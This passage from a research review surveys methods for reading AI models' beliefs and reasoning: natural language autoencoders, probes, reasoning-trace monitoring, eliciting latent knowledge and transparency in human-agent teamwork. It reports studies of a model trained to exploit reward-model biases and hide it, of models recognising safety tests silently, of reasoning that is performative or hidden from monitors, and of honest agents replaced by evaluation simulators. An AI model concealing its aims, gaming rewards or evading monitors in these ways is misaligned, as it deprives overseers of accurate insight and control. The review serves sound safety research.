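An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never processed activations in place of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text. They had asked Claude to list the four or five features of a passage that would matter most for predicting what comes next. This training brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbaliser then learned by reinforcement, with higher rewards for smaller squared errors, while the reconstructor learned to rebuild activations from the verbaliser's latest descriptions. The descriptions kept the summaries'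 style of short paragraphs with topic headings throughout.

The user of an autoencoder doesn't have to ask anything, but its designers already chose a question by training it to find what helps predict the next words. The facts most useful for that may not be the most useful to a partner who wants to know what would change the agent's advice.

### One activation, from description to test

In one example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "starving rabbit". They took the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. From this activation, the verbaliser described humorous verse about an animal that eats carrots and suggested several endings with "rabbit" or "habit". It also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", which was not in the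 prompt.

To find out whether this plan affected the poem, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited description into two activations. Writing *Δ* for the difference between them, the researchers replaced the model's activation at the line break with

*h* + *α* ‖*h*‖ · *Δ* / ‖*Δ*‖,

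where *α* sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Inserting the rebuilt activation directly, without adding it to the original, had no effect on Opus 4.6. The description had found something that influenced the output, but it was an incomplete account of the plan.

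The edit may merely have made the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that another experiment avoids. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit named no number, so it seems to have changed what the model treated as true about the reward. But the behaviour is fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

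The best argument for leaving out the question comes from a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. It seemed to have inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

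An investigator with an oracle would have had to think to ask about the user's native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an oracle could answer such a question with a plausible guess. They trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

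### The layer, the position and the stretch of transcript

Someone still has to decide which activation the verbaliser reads. The choice of layer mattered in a test with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden aim. Its training included documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. AI investigators had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting biases in its scoring.

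Investigators with a natural language autoencoder could discover this without access to the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a fixed set of learned features, did not reliably help. But natural language autoencoders didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases that investigators found, and they didn't help when investigators could search the collection containing the fictitious documents. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the network. Explanations from one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but never the concept of a reward model. The researchers knew which layer to try because earlier work had located a related feature there.

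The choice of token position mattered when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked whether Opus 4.6 recognises safety tests without saying so. They described 50 random tokens from each response and marked the transcript if any description referred to a test. This method marked more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. It also marked two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as it should if the descriptions track the model's suspicion. But in a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model's own text did. Fifty tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage, and even descriptions of tokens next to an explicit remark about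 testing failed to mention it.

Describing every token would solve the sampling problem, but each description is about 500 tokens long, so a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens. A coding agent can easily exceed that length in six hours, so somebody must first decide which part of the transcript to examine.

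### Longer transcripts and longer training

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce these choices in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, they gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once, so the user no longer has to choose a layer. They also gave it a weighted summary of earlier positions. But the reconstructor still rebuilds only the activation at layer 24, so training rewards information from other layers only if it helps rebuild that activation.

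For long transcripts, the researchers averaged the activations over a window of *w* tokens and described the average, which cuts the number of descriptions by a factor of *w*. The best width depended on what they were looking for. Descriptions mentioned a secret word mostly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging over more tokens obscured it. But when a model made up a missing record, the description of almost any token in the invented passage could reveal that the model represented the record as false, so a wider window helped until it extended beyond the passage. Training the autoencoder on windows of up to 256 tokens made wide windows work better for secret words, but users still have to choose a width, and they may not know how many tokens carry the information.

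Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions help with tasks that resemble an audit, and tracked the scores over 500 rounds of training. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. The table shows how six of them changed afterwards.

| What the description had to reveal | Score after round 100 |
| --- | --- |
| The secret word a model was hinting at | Kept rising for most of training |
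| A concept that researchers had injected into the activations | Kept rising for most of training |
| The period in which somebody wrote a passage of prose | Fell |
| A method the model could have used to solve a maths problem | Fell |
| The age group of a blog's author | No improvement |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | No improvement |

The reconstruction score kept improving throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a description has limited room, so details that help rebuild the activation may take the place of details that help an investigator. An autoencoder's designers therefore also choose the context when they decide how long to train it.

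The test with misleading hints is the closest of these to a question with a contrast case. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a prompt with 30 multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the hint and asked again to see whether the hint had caused the error. The descriptions had to reveal whether it had, without the second run. Neither longer training nor any of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements helped. They point to other experiments in which methods that read activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. An activation may contain what the model represents now but little about what it would have done with a different prompt.

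Descriptions of a model's activations can still contain information that the model can't report. Qwen3-8B guessed an author's age, native language or historical period more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, for almost all of 32 wordings of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. A partner with a strong model to read the agent's transcript may therefore gain less from descriptions of the agent's activations.

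### False descriptions that reconstruct well

The invented heading in the poetry example was typical. Verbalisers made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found hardly changed during training. Claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about details. In describing a text on Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking specific claims against the transcript.

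Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by having another model reward accurate ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbaliser's descriptions became vague, since a vague claim is hard to get wrong. Doing it only for a final 50 rounds substantially improved accuracy and made the descriptions only slightly vaguer.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, argues that the false claims result from the training objective. If the verbaliser writes that the backup dates from Monday when the date in the log is Tuesday, and the reconstructor produces the same activation for both days, training doesn't penalise the error. Dingeto tested this on a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B by replacing specific claims one at a time with false alternatives and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the descriptions scored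 0.84, but the reconstruction depended detectably on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive. When a topic was known to be in the activation, a similar check detected it only 28% of the time. Rewording a whole description barely lowered its score, whereas hiding its content words ruined it, so the reconstructor seems to work mainly from the gist.

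Dingeto also found a worse failure in small artificial tasks where the truth was known exactly. The verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on but a separately trained one could make little use of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their autoencoders, whose scores fell only slightly when they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French.

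Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can rule out such codes. If the verbaliser always wrote "fresh" for an old backup and "old" for a fresh one, and the reconstructor swapped the words back, every reconstruction score would stay the same. But a partner who read the description would conclude the opposite of what the activation contained.

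Denamganaï then measured directly how well a reader can tell a true account from a false one. For each of about 190 conversations, a model wrote a true account and several rivals that changed one or two claims. Another model, the judge, had to pick out the true one. On the scale used, 0% is the score with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% is a perfect ranking. With the autoencoder's description as evidence, the judge scored 12% for one monitored model and about 25% for another. With the transcript, it scored 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation they came from. With an activation oracle's answers, the judge scored 19%, although the oracle received only one generic question and never saw the rival accounts.

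These accounts concerned the text of the conversation, so a transcript was bound to do well. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether a hint had caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the transcript. A probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of this information. Probes did better because a researcher had already specified which property to detect. The next part of the evidence on belief states also relies on probes.

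Dingeto's remedy changes the model under study instead of the verbaliser. Small predictors added during the model's training make it keep certain content easy to read from its activations. In the artificial tasks, new verbalisers then stated this content correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. In a small pretrained language model, they stated it correctly 44% to 46% of the time, compared with almost never without the change. An independent probe also ranked a true claim above a false one with 96% probability, up from 82%. But someone has to choose the content before training, which requires a list of relevant facts that an open-ended task doesn't allow.

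False details do less harm if a partner uses a description only to decide where to look. Suppose a description of the agent's activations mentions an old backup but gets its date wrong. The partner can find the right date in the log, and the description has still narrowed the search from thousands of lines to one. But the partner can't use a log to confirm what the agent intends, and that is where they would most need the description to be accurate.

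Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic were similarly cautious when they used autoencoders in the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. They treated the descriptions as a source of hypotheses and checked their findings with other methods. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods like these that monitor activations directly.

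### Choosing by modelling the listener

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model under study adapt its explanations to the user, whereas a verbaliser writes the same kind of description for every reader. In agentic interpretability, the model explains itself over several turns of conversation. It works out what the user knows and where they are confused, and uses this to decide what to explain next, sometimes without waiting for a question. The aim is for the user to form an accurate picture of the model in return.

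Kim and colleagues argue that a model with no information about its user can explain complex matters only by luck or by saying a great deal. A good teacher finds out what a student already understands and starts slightly beyond it. Kim and colleagues imagine a chess program that detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play, and sets puzzles to match. The model then takes over the work of describing what the user knows and finding the right question. It may keep its picture of the user implicit in the conversation or write it down. The user can correct a mistaken assumption, such as that they know what a backup is for, only if the model writes it down.

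This approach depends on the model cooperating. A deceptive model could use what it believes about the user to mislead them more effectively, and even an honest one may not know what produced its advice. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may miss important behaviour, and for high-stakes safety work they recommend methods that inspect the network directly. They also propose combining the two by having the model explain what has changed while researchers alter its internal activity. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it doesn't control.

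The proposal is also hard to test, and Kim and colleagues offer hypothetical examples instead of experiments. The user's replies determine what the model says next, so the explanation differs from user to user, and researchers can't score it without users taking part. Language models could play the users in early trials. Kim and colleagues say researchers ultimately have to measure whether people do better at a real task, such as finding a fault in a model faster.

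Simulated listeners can also help choose what to say. *SNAPE-PM* (2025) builds a model of the particular partner and uses it to adapt the explanation during the conversation. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) ranks explanations by how well a simulated listener plans with them. Planning success is a stricter standard than GOMA's, which rewards any message that changes the listener's plan, even for the worse. In the migration case, a simulated partner who hears only "80% risk" would wait until tomorrow, while one who hears that the backup is two days old might make a new one and migrate tonight. If a new backup makes the migration safe, the second explanation ranks higher.

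Such a ranking doesn't require anyone to mark the relevant log lines, because a line is relevant if it improves the plan. But the designer must first describe the task, as in model reconciliation, and must also describe what the simulated listener wants and can do, which model reconciliation doesn't require.

A model of the partner can also be used to find a contrast case when the partner hasn't named one. A description of the agent's activations can be used this way only if the agent has already guessed which alternative the partner has in mind.

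## Measurements of belief and reasoning inside language models

An agent that shares only its beliefs, goals and intentions has to share the ones it really has. Checking this requires a way to find out what the agent believes without relying on its account of how it reached its advice. If its beliefs can be learned only from its reasoning, sharing beliefs alone is not a separate option from sharing the reasoning.

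In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes what a full solution would look like. He proposes thought logging, in which a second system takes an AI system's internal states as input and lists what the AI believes, wants and considers probable as it works. For a chess program, the log might state that the program has the goal of winning, is 80% confident that moving its queen to f8 will win, and now has the goal of making that move.

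Each entry combines a proposition with an attitude towards it, and a partner needs both. If a coding agent's log contains only "the database is offline tonight", a partner can't tell whether the agent expects this or is trying to bring it about.

A thought log alone would not show which beliefs support a piece of advice. After six hours the agent has thousands of beliefs, and "the backup is two days old" is a supporting belief only because the advice depends on it. An agent that shares its actual supporting beliefs therefore also reveals a little of its reasoning. Chalmers uses "reason logging" for recording such links between beliefs and advice, and "mechanism logging" for recording the internal processes behind the beliefs. GOMA did not have to identify supporting beliefs, because it chose facts that would change the partner's plan, whether or not they had produced the agent's own.

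No log of beliefs could be complete either, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests logging only the beliefs that are active at the time, the most significant ones, or those that match a query. The last two options again require someone to choose the context, by deciding which beliefs are significant or by writing the query.

### Which tools need the proposition in advance

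Chalmers judges four existing tools by how close they come to a thought log.

| Tool | Must somebody name the proposition first? | Main weakness as a thought log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal tracing | Yes | Handles one fact at a time, and the results depend on the wording |
| Probe | Yes | Needs training cases whose truth is known, and is hard to extend to goals |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | Finds mostly concepts, not whole propositions |
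| Reasoning trace | No | Can be unfaithful and leaves a lot out |

Causal tracing locates where a network stores a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, by swapping activations between a normal and a corrupted prompt, as in the circuit experiments. After researchers edited that part of a model to put the tower in Rome, the model advised people to fly there to see it. But when given a sentence about a tower in Rome to complete, it did not fill in "the Eiffel Tower". A person with the edited belief would probably make the connection in both directions.

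Sparse autoencoders find concepts inside a model without being given a list of facts to look for. One that researchers built for a 2024 Claude model had 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and about 100 of them were active at a time. But a list of active concepts is a poor substitute for a belief, because it doesn't show how the concepts are related. If the list contains "backup", "replica" and "old", the partner still doesn't know whether the backup or the replica is old.

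Researchers can combine some probes to read whole propositions from a model's activations. One team trained separate probes for people's names, for countries, and for which name and country belonged together. The team could then read from the activations that Greg lives in Italy without having trained a probe on that sentence, but someone still had to decide that names and countries mattered. Natural language autoencoders, which came later, write whole sentences without anyone choosing such categories first, though they often get the details wrong.

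### When a probe has found a belief

Researchers train a truth probe by collecting statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", recording a model's activations for each, and training a classifier to separate the true statements from the false ones. The classifier may learn something that only correlates with truth in those examples. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, tested two early methods and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. One of them, when trained on affirmative statements, did not generalise to negated ones. A probe that can't distinguish "the backup is old" from "the backup is not old" does not measure what the model believes about the backup.

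In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the same two philosophers set out four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the representation should usually be correct on matters where we would expect the model to know the truth.
- **Coherence:** it should fit with the model's other representations, for instance by treating a statement and its negation as opposites.
- **Uniformity:** it should work in the same way across subjects, from geography to databases.
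- **Use:** the model should rely on it when producing its output.

A classic experiment on the board game Othello tested whether a network uses the information that probes find in it. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves, then used probes to read from its activations which pieces were on which squares. When they altered the activations so that the probe read a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. But Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that researchers got very different results depending on whether they described the squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

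More recent results are better than the early ones. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) found that pushing activations along the directions identified by probes reliably changed what the models did afterwards. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that worked across subjects, though coherence was only moderate. This supports reading a particular belief from a model without its reasoning, if somebody knows which belief to look for. A partner could use a probe to check whether the agent treats the backup as old, but not to discover beliefs that the partner hasn't thought of.

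### Answers that appear in the activations before the trace

A language model can have a belief about an answer long before its text reveals it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two openly available models that write long reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions. The easier ones came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level biology, chemistry or physics.

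The researchers stopped each trace at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe used the activations for all the text so far. It had to learn which tokens to weight most heavily, because ordinary probes that used a single token did hardly better than chance.
- Forced answering cut the trace off and made the model choose an option at once.
- A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the text so far. It named the answer to which the text was committed, or reported that there wasn't one yet.

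On the easier questions, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up only later. On the harder questions, all three started much lower and improved gradually. To compare the cases, Boppana and colleagues calculated the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. A value near 0 means that additional text helped both about equally.

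| Model | Easier questions (MMLU-Redux) | Harder questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is very clear for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, the figure for harder questions is still about half the figure for easier ones, so difficulty does not remove the gap in every model.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the model's answer with more than 90% confidence as soon as the question ended. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. In another example, about a line of Python code, the probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in an older version of the language. At step 38 the model's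 reasoning turned to the difference between versions, and the probe's prediction changed along with the text.

A trace that continues after the model has settled on an answer misrepresents how the model reached it, even if the trace's argument is sound. If the agent writes three pages weighing both sides before it advises postponing the migration, the partner will probably assume that the decision was close and that one more fact might change it. That assumption is wrong if the activations already strongly indicated "postpone" from the first line.

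Boppana and colleagues use the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation to explain the mismatch. In that account, listeners rely on speakers to be relevant, truthful, brief and clear. Training that rewards correct final answers tends to keep a trace relevant and mostly truthful, but it does little to make the model write briefly or state a conclusion as soon as it has one.

How early a model's answer becomes readable depends on the model's size as well as the question's difficulty. The researchers also tested four smaller models from the same family, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On the easier questions, the full-sized model's answer was readable almost immediately. For the smallest model, readings of the answer were close to chance at first, and the answer became readable mainly in the second half of the trace. A more capable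 model presumably knows more answers without working them out, so a larger share of what it writes on a given question will be performative.

### Changes of mind and stopping early

Traces often contain steps in which the model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. If these steps were for show, they should be just as common when the model is certain. Boppana and colleagues found 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on the easier questions in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. About 20 in 1,000 steps in those traces were of this kind, compared with 45 in 1,000 in the others. Expressions of doubt therefore carry information about real uncertainty. But the claim in the paper's summary that they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts of belief is too strong for a difference of roughly two to one.

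Within a trace, the timing of reconsiderations relative to jumps in the probe's reading was much less clear. For DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions, reconsiderations were twice as common shortly after a jump as at other times. For GPT-OSS, they tended to come before the jump, and the patterns changed when the researchers counted over more or fewer steps. A partner who reads "wait, that can't be right" learns that the agent found the question hard, but not exactly when it changed its mind or whether writing those words caused the change.

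The probe's confidence was well calibrated, so Boppana and colleagues also used it to stop traces early. They report using up to 80% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% fewer on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The savings depend on the confidence threshold. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on the easier questions, and stopping it at 80% confidence saved 50% on the harder ones. It kept 97% of its original accuracy in both cases.

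These results only partly separate belief from reasoning. Someone can read the model's answer to an easy question and ignore its reasoning trace, but the model has no settled answer to a hard question until it has worked through it. The probe also predicted only which of four answers the model would give, not the beliefs behind that answer. An open-ended recommendation such as "postpone the migration" doesn't come from a fixed set of options.

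### Making traces better records

Models can do a growing amount of reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better text prediction during pretraining and to some architectural changes. It concludes that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

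*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), however, reports that larger models follow their written steps more than smaller ones do, regardless of post-training. Both findings can be true, because a model that could have answered without a trace may still change its answer if somebody alters a step in the trace.

Developers can also train models to produce traces that are easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its trace is informative about its output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. They first tried the training on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, for instance because earlier training had compressed the traces or taught the model to evade a monitor. Monitoring improved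 in all three. In models with ordinary traces, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict and the trace more relevant to the final answer.

The reward needs no labelled examples or monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor. But a trace can be informative without being faithful. A model could get much of the reward by stating its conclusion in the first line and then giving an argument unrelated to how it reached that conclusion. Such a trace would help a partner who wants the conclusion early, but not one who wants to predict the agent's next mistake.

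### One belief inferred from sixteen responses

Testing whether a model acts on a belief doesn't require looking inside the model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number could predict a model's responses to many different questions about the same uncertain fact. If so, it is useful to call that number the model's degree of belief.

The study tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. A case could be a patient who may have chronic kidney disease, a player who may be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, or a social science experiment in which one of two conditions produced the higher average. Each model gave 16 separate responses to every case. Three were probability estimates, one given as a plain number, and the other 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient.

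Smolin and Wilder treat the belief *z* as a hidden number between 0 and 1. The reported probability should on average equal *z*, and the chance that the model takes an action is

logit Pr(action | *z*) = *α* + *β* · logit(*z*), with *β* > 0,

where logit(*p*) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Each type of decision has its own *α* and *β*, estimated from other cases. Because *β* is positive, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. Suppose that *α* = ln 4 and *β* = 2 for testing a patient. A model with a 20% belief in the disease then orders the test 20% of the time, one with a belief of a third orders it half of the time, and one with a 50% belief orders it 80% of the time. A larger *β* would make the switch from not testing to testing sharper.

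The researchers then inferred *z* from some of a model's responses to a new case and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

For the best models, most of this work was unnecessary. Their answer to one plain request for a probability recovered more than 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other responses. For example, if those responses together ranked 90% of pairs correctly, which is 40 points above chance, the single answer would have to rank more than 86% correctly, which is 36 points above chance.

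The probability a model states can be informative and still not match how the model acts. Smolin and Wilder tested for this by posing the same choice in three forms. They told the model to act if the probability was above a third, or that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it could bet on the event at 2 to 1. The model should start to act at the same probability in all three. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet, but the strongest mostly treated the three forms alike. The design builds on *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026), which asked for beliefs and actions in separate conversations so that stating a belief could not influence the choice.

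This helps a partner who wants only a verdict and a confidence level, because asking a capable model for a number reveals most of what there is to know about how it will act. It does not show that the number is accurate or which beliefs support it. If a model gives a 70% chance of kidney disease, the partner can't tell from that number whether age or blood pressure drove the estimate. The questions were also short and had two possible outcomes, and Smolin and Wilder leave testing the approach on other tasks to later research.

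Their last experiment shows how far such a belief depends on reasoning. They had a model reason about a case several times from the same starting point without stating a probability. They then had several copies of the model continue from each piece of reasoning and state a probability. For the two models they tested, differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case. A fresh copy of the agent, given only the task, may therefore hold a different belief from the copy that has worked on it for six hours, so finding out what the agent believes about tonight's backup requires asking the copy that has the transcript.

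### Answers that nobody can check

Smolin and Wilder's models had no evident reason to misreport their beliefs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a harder situation, in which a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and people use it to choose a plan whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans would look good only because they tamper with the cameras. The model has to represent the tampering to predict the footage correctly, but nothing in the footage reveals it. The problem is how to train the model to report such facts when the people training it can't check them. ARC, the research centre that published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

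Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem into mathematics. They distinguish truth from honesty. If *Y* is the fact in question, the answer *y* is truthful when *Y* = *y*. It is honest when *y* is the most probable value by the agent's own lights, that is, when

Prᴬ(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Prᴬ(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every alternative *ŷ*,

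where *o* is what the agent has observed and Prᴬ stands for the agent's own probabilities. One of their theorems states that, in suitable environments, an agent that is capable enough and has enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. This suggests an obvious plan, which is to reward true answers and hope for an honest agent.

The plan can fail because a different policy, an evaluation simulator, gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge correct and so earns the same reward. For example, if engineers train an agent to report the condition of backups using only backups they can assess correctly themselves, an evaluation simulator would score as well as the policy they intended.

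| Backup | Agent's belief | Engineer's judgement | Honest answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | Intact | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| Visibly damaged | Damaged | Damaged | Damaged | Damaged |
| Damaged in a way the engineer can't see | Damaged | Intact | Damaged | Intact |

Training covers only the first two rows, where both policies always give the right answer, so a training method that selects agents only by performance cannot distinguish them. Friedl and colleagues prove that such a method may therefore produce the simulator even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, as long as the evaluator would make one elsewhere. If the evaluator makes systematic mistakes in training that the agent can learn, the honest agent loses reward whenever the evaluator is wrong, so every optimal agent is a simulator.

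The mathematical problem is easier than the real one because it assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question refers clearly to one of those variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. Dropping these assumptions is unlikely to make honesty easier to guarantee, since it would bring back the mismatch between world models that ARC considers central. The result depends most on a further assumption, that training doesn't favour any agent over another that performs equally well. Real training methods usually do, because they reach some solutions more easily than others, and they might happen to favour the honest agent. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that training will produce a dishonest agent.

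It also covers only training that depends on the agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback, which would break the tie by examining the agent's internals. But an ordinary probe trained on the first two rows of the table may learn to detect "an engineer would call this intact" instead of "this is intact", because both give the same labels for those rows. Friedman and Duede similarly worry that probes for truth may track what experts widely believe.

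Often the practical solution for a partner is to make a hidden fact observable. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, whose position astronomers had only inferred until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, an agent that thinks a backup is damaged can propose restoring it to a spare machine, so the partner can see the result without trusting the agent's report.

### Belief and acceptance

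Friedman and Duede's main objection would apply even to a probe that reliably tracked truth. People act on some propositions without believing them. An engineer may believe that last night's backup is fine and still plan tonight's work as if it had failed, because so much depends on the backup. Philosophers call this acceptance. Like beliefs, acceptances guide action, are somewhat consistent with one another and occur across many subjects, so a representation could pass most of the tests for belief and still be an acceptance.

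A belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while an acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to detect this difference, and that even designing suitable training data would be a research task. They would instead start by varying a model's prompts, tools and earlier conversation and observing its behaviour.

Researchers could test this objection. They could leave the backup log unchanged and raise the cost of losing records from a hundred pounds to a million, then restore the original cost and change the date in the log. If a probe has found a belief, its reading should change with the date but not with the cost. Mendozza and Søgaard's results don't settle whether probes find beliefs or acceptances, since altering an acceptance would change a model's behaviour too.

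Smolin and Wilder's experiment comes closer, although it used no probes. They told models to treat a missed case as 2 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so a model that followed the instructions should have lowered its threshold for acting from a 33% probability to 5% as the ratio rose. One hidden number per case predicted the best models' decisions well across this range, and the strongest model's thresholds moved roughly as instructed. We would expect this result if the models' beliefs stayed stable while only the stakes changed. But the stakes were only described in a prompt, and a model may behave differently when it is about to alter a real database.

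The two attitudes call for different responses from the partner. An agent that reports only "the backup is unusable" may lead its partner to delete the backup. If the agent was merely planning for the worst, it should say that it puts the chance of damage at 20% and is treating the backup as unusable because the loss would be severe.

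## Experiments with people and AI agents working on a shared task

An agent can report its beliefs accurately and still not help its partner. Researchers study what does help by having people work alongside an agent and varying what the agent tells them. Most of these experiments use simulated robots or small games, and the agents are simple by the standards of 2026. They follow hand-written rules, search for plans or have learned to play a single game.

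### Three levels of transparency

Many of the experiments build on a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides what an agent can share about itself into three levels. The model draws on a theory of situation awareness, which is a person's understanding of what is going on around them and what will happen next, and on a standard design for software agents that represents beliefs, desires and intentions.

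| Level | What the agent shares | In the migration case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | It has finished checking the database, wants to lose no records and proposes to wait |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | The backup is two days old, and a failed migration could destroy everything added since |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, the chance of success and the uncertainty | Going ahead tonight carries an 80% risk of losing records |

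Chen and colleagues don't think a person always needs all three levels. Someone who has to decide quickly may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its likely outcome (level 3). This is close to sharing mental states and a verdict without the reasoning, so comparing it with all three levels would be a good test of whether partners need the reasoning.

However, level 2 combines a supporting belief (the age of the backup) with part of an argument (the step from an old backup to lost records). If people work better with level 2, they may have needed only the belief.

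The model is meant to help people trust the agent as much as it deserves. Chen and colleagues point out that people should trust an agent less if the interface shows that it is unreliable. They assess trust by whether people accept the agent's good plans and reject its bad ones. They also allow for people who rightly reject a bad plan but replace it with another bad one, which a count of acceptances and rejections would not show.

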